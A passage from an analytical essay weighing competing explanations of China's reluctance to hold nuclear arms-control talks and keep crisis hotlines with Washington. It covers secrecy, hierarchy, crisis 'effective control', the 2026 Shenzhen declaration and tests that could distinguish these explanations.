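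Zhao thinks they are wrong because China undermines stability "even by Beijing's standards" when it rejects serious arms control talks, transparency and even basic confidence-building measures. American officials lose faith in cooperation and expand their own nuclear forces and missile defences. China's military cooperation with Russia alarms Europeans, and France and Britain rebuild their arsenals. Beijing then sees a more dangerous world and concludes that it needs still more weapons.

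Whether Zhao is right depends on whether one uses Beijing's narrow or broad sense of strategic stability. In the narrow sense, China is facing the arms race and the interceptors it says it fears, but in the broad sense it is getting much of what it wants, as Zhao himself says when he describes Trump's caution over Taiwan. Chinese leaders who care most about the political relationship could accept his account of the facts and still continue the current policy.

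His argument also combines the effects of secrecy with those of the build-up. An openly announced expansion to more than 600 warheads would have alarmed Washington too. Zhao says the United States chose not to renew New START because the treaty left China out. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes the treaty's end to China's build-up and Russia's war in Ukraine, neither of which would have disappeared if Beijing had been more open.

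China's secrecy is clearly harmful in the case of missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as the DF-26, which can reach much of the Asia-Pacific. China has never indicated how many of these missiles have nuclear roles, so American experts often assume that most do and therefore suspect China of preparing to use nuclear weapons first in a regional war. Giving a rough figure would weaken that suspicion without revealing where the missiles are.

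Zhao therefore proposes starting with short-range nuclear forces. Each government would say what it needs to see in the other's forces and deployments to believe a commitment not to use nuclear weapons first. Later, Washington might limit tactical nuclear weapons in Asia in return for limits on comparable Chinese systems. Zhao thinks a discussion framed around preventing nuclear war has the best chance of interesting Xi.

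In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, published in September 2026, Zhao puts less emphasis on deliberate strategy and argues that gaps in perception increasingly shape the nuclear relationship. Mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They therefore consider American strategy aggressive but not China's. Americans see China's unexplained nuclear expansion and expect Beijing to make nuclear threats, as they think any nuclear power would. Zhao sees little prospect of an early arms control agreement and wants each government to examine how its policies look to the other.

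This makes his views hard to cite in support of the simple theory that China withholds talks for leverage. If Chinese officials have misread American intentions, some of their refusals are mistakes that better information could change. If they are withholding talks to gain something, it will not help much unless Washington also offers what they want.

### "Effective control" of crises

A less charitable explanation is that China finds uncertainty useful. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese experts have described crises as opportunities to signal resolve and to gain strategic advantage and leverage in negotiations. About 25 years ago, Chinese military strategists began to develop a concept of "escalation control". The armed forces now seem to draw on an idea of "effective control", which means shaping a crisis to serve China's goals, by escalating if necessary. A hotline could make this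 harder, because American officials would be less easily frightened if they knew what China intended.

*Who Wants Stability?*, by Ariga, a researcher at the Japan Institute of International Affairs, applies similar reasoning to peacetime. Ariga thinks China benefits from keeping Washington unsure of the size and direction of China's forces, because this gives it time to close the gap. The argument overlaps with Wu's, but Ariga also sees secrecy as a way to keep a rival from organising against China until China is stronger.

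The evidence for deliberate exploitation is thin. It consists mostly of military writing, and Americans have written similar things, including Schelling in his advice on Berlin. A wish to control crises isn't necessarily a reason to reject hotlines either, because a commander who wants to escalate by a limited amount has good reason to make sure the enemy doesn't mistake the move for a larger one. The Chinese authors CNA surveyed worry that new technologies make escalation harder to control, partly because it may be unclear which side struck first.

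Zhao's account of Chinese war planning points to another limit. He writes that Beijing increasingly expects to have the stronger conventional forces in East Asia and expects the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power. China would therefore want to keep a war conventional. It might welcome American uncertainty about whether Chinese ships will give way in the South China Sea, but American uncertainty about whether Chinese missiles are about to launch could lead to a nuclear war, which China expects to lose.

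### A hierarchy in which nobody may answer

The last explanation is organizational and doesn't depend on China having a strategic motive. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which instructions move down more readily than information moves up, and officials below the top have little authority. An official who dealt directly with a foreign government in a crisis could be accused of being under foreign influence, so waiting for the leadership is safer.

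Recent purges have probably made this worse. Zhao writes that Chinese generals increasingly fear looking disloyal and are less willing to support unpopular ideas such as arms control talks. He is writing about peacetime policy, but an officer who is afraid to recommend a meeting is also unlikely to go beyond his instructions on a crisis hotline.

Hierarchy is a good explanation for delay but a poor one for outright refusal. It fits the twelve hours the American ambassador waited in 2001, but it does not explain why Jiang Zemin, who was at the top of the system, refused President Clinton's call in 1999. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry gave a political reason for refusing to talk, so someone had already decided to refuse.

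If hierarchy were the main obstacle, practical changes would help more than concessions. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Washington appoint a non-political coordinator, attached to the National Security Council, who would stay on when administrations change and get to know the Chinese leadership. They also favour regular, discreet meetings between designated officials, modelled on the 1950s talks, because Beijing might be less likely to cancel a meeting that few people know about.

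### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua published the full text of their declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It has only four numbered points, three of which concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date, agenda or steps for it. They also commit themselves to "strategic stability" but do not say whether they mean it in the narrow or the broad sense.

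Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The promise of a three-way dialogue is new, and so is the absence of the demand for deep American and Russian cuts first, which the Arms Control Association noticed in Xi's statement for the summit. In October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson had pointed to the gap between the arsenals and called it "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join nuclear arms control talks.

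This may be less of a change than it seems. The October answer was about Trump's claim that denuclearisation talks were under way, while the leaders in Shenzhen agreed to discuss risks. China could attend those discussions and still reject limits, which is consistent with Wu's distinction between limits and risk reduction. Nor has China necessarily withdrawn a demand by leaving it out of one statement.

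Most experts were cautious. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the sentence about nuclear war "positive" but asks for action on disarmament. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and nobody would be forced to comply. The Russian scholar Dmitry Suslov told Xinhua's Russian service that the summit began a process and mattered as a display of understanding, not for any concrete decision.

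Before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) said it would be significant if the leaders committed to expert dialogues and gave clear directives to begin them. The declaration contains the commitment but no directives.

Little has come of the summit so far. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. In Global Times' *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026), Andrey Kortunov of the Russian International Affairs Council suggests that the meeting might lead to a three-way crisis channel. Diplomats, officers and experts could later use it to compare threats and plan confidence-building measures. No government has announced such a channel.

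The political explanation fits Shenzhen best. Relations had improved since May, Trump had adopted Xi's formula, and Xi hosted the presidents of the two largest nuclear powers as an equal. China gave up nothing in return, as one would expect if its leaders think their present course is working.

China's weakness explains why the declaration is vague, but not its timing. Between July 2024, when China suspended its talks with Washington, and November 2026, the United States announced Golden Dome, which probably made Chinese planners more worried about the future of their deterrent. If weakness were the only reason for China's reluctance, China should have become less willing to talk. Wu could answer that its new silos and submarines have made China more confident anyway.

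If hierarchy explains China's reluctance, we would expect a short statement from the leaders and then a wait for instructions. This is roughly what has happened, but hierarchy does not explain why Xi agreed. The declaration is almost no evidence about whether China is exploiting uncertainty, since a promise to hold a dialogue does not oblige China to answer a call.

It does count against the stronger claims that China will not discuss nuclear risks until the superpowers have cut their arsenals, and that it will not do so until it reaches parity.

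### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations could be true at once because they apply to different decisions. Weakness probably best explains what China refuses to reveal, and politics probably best explains when it agrees to meet. Hierarchy slows its answers in a crisis, and China's leaders may sometimes choose to use the delay to their advantage.

These explanations can also strengthen one another. A purge makes officers follow the political line more closely, so a quarrel over Taiwan can stop even a harmless technical exchange. A country that feels weak may value both secrecy and the bargaining power it gains by withholding talks. American behaviour can also confirm Wu's account of how Beijing sees arms control. Ten days before Shenzhen, *Trilateral “Denuclearization”* (Williams, 2026) advised Washington to use the talks to promote transparency and to "out-compete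 Beijing and Moscow in nuclear diplomacy". A Chinese official who already sees arms control as a tool of the strong would take this advice as proof.

### Observations that would tell them apart

Washington has usually given Beijing neither the military restraint that Wu asks for nor the political acceptance that Zhao thinks Chinese leaders want, so their effects are hard to separate. It is now offering friendlier political relations while building Golden Dome. If China agreed in 2027 to regular launch notices, or gave a rough figure for its nuclear-armed DF-26s, without any limit on American interceptors, that would be strong evidence against the weakness explanation. If China instead became more open after the United States capped its interceptors but made a large arms sale to Taiwan, that would support Wu's explanation over Zhao's.

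China's response to an arms sale alone would also be informative, much more so than the declaration. Suppose someone thought before Shenzhen that weakness and politics were equally likely to be the main cause of China's reluctance. If a vague declaration was 80 per cent likely under the political explanation and 60 per cent likely under weakness, the summit should raise their confidence in politics only from 50 to 57 per cent. Then suppose Washington approves a large sale to Taiwan and China keeps the new dialogue going. If that was 20 per cent likely under the political explanation and 70 per cent likely under weakness, their confidence in politics should fall from 57 to about 28 per cent. These percentages are invented, but readers who substitute their own will probably also find that the arms sale matters more.

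According to the Arms Control Association, Chinese and American officials met quietly on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Judging from Wu's history, this subject is especially sensitive for Beijing. If the meetings continued during a public quarrel over Taiwan, that would suggest that privacy matters more than the political climate. If China let outsiders check its test site, that would be hard to reconcile with the view that a tradition of secrecy explains its reluctance.

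Comparing how quickly Beijing answers urgent calls from Moscow and from Washington would help separate the hierarchy explanation from the exploitation one. If Russian officials also wait hours or days, the system is slow with everyone, whereas an answer within minutes would mean Beijing is choosing to keep Americans waiting.

Ruhl's text line with receipts would be another test, provided Xi authorised duty officers in advance to send the receipts. If they sent them promptly in a crisis, that would suggest hierarchy had been the main obstacle. If receipts came promptly during exercises but stopped whenever a real confrontation began, the silence would almost certainly be deliberate. Americans would still have to work out whether Beijing was seeking an advantage in the crisis or punishing them for causing it.
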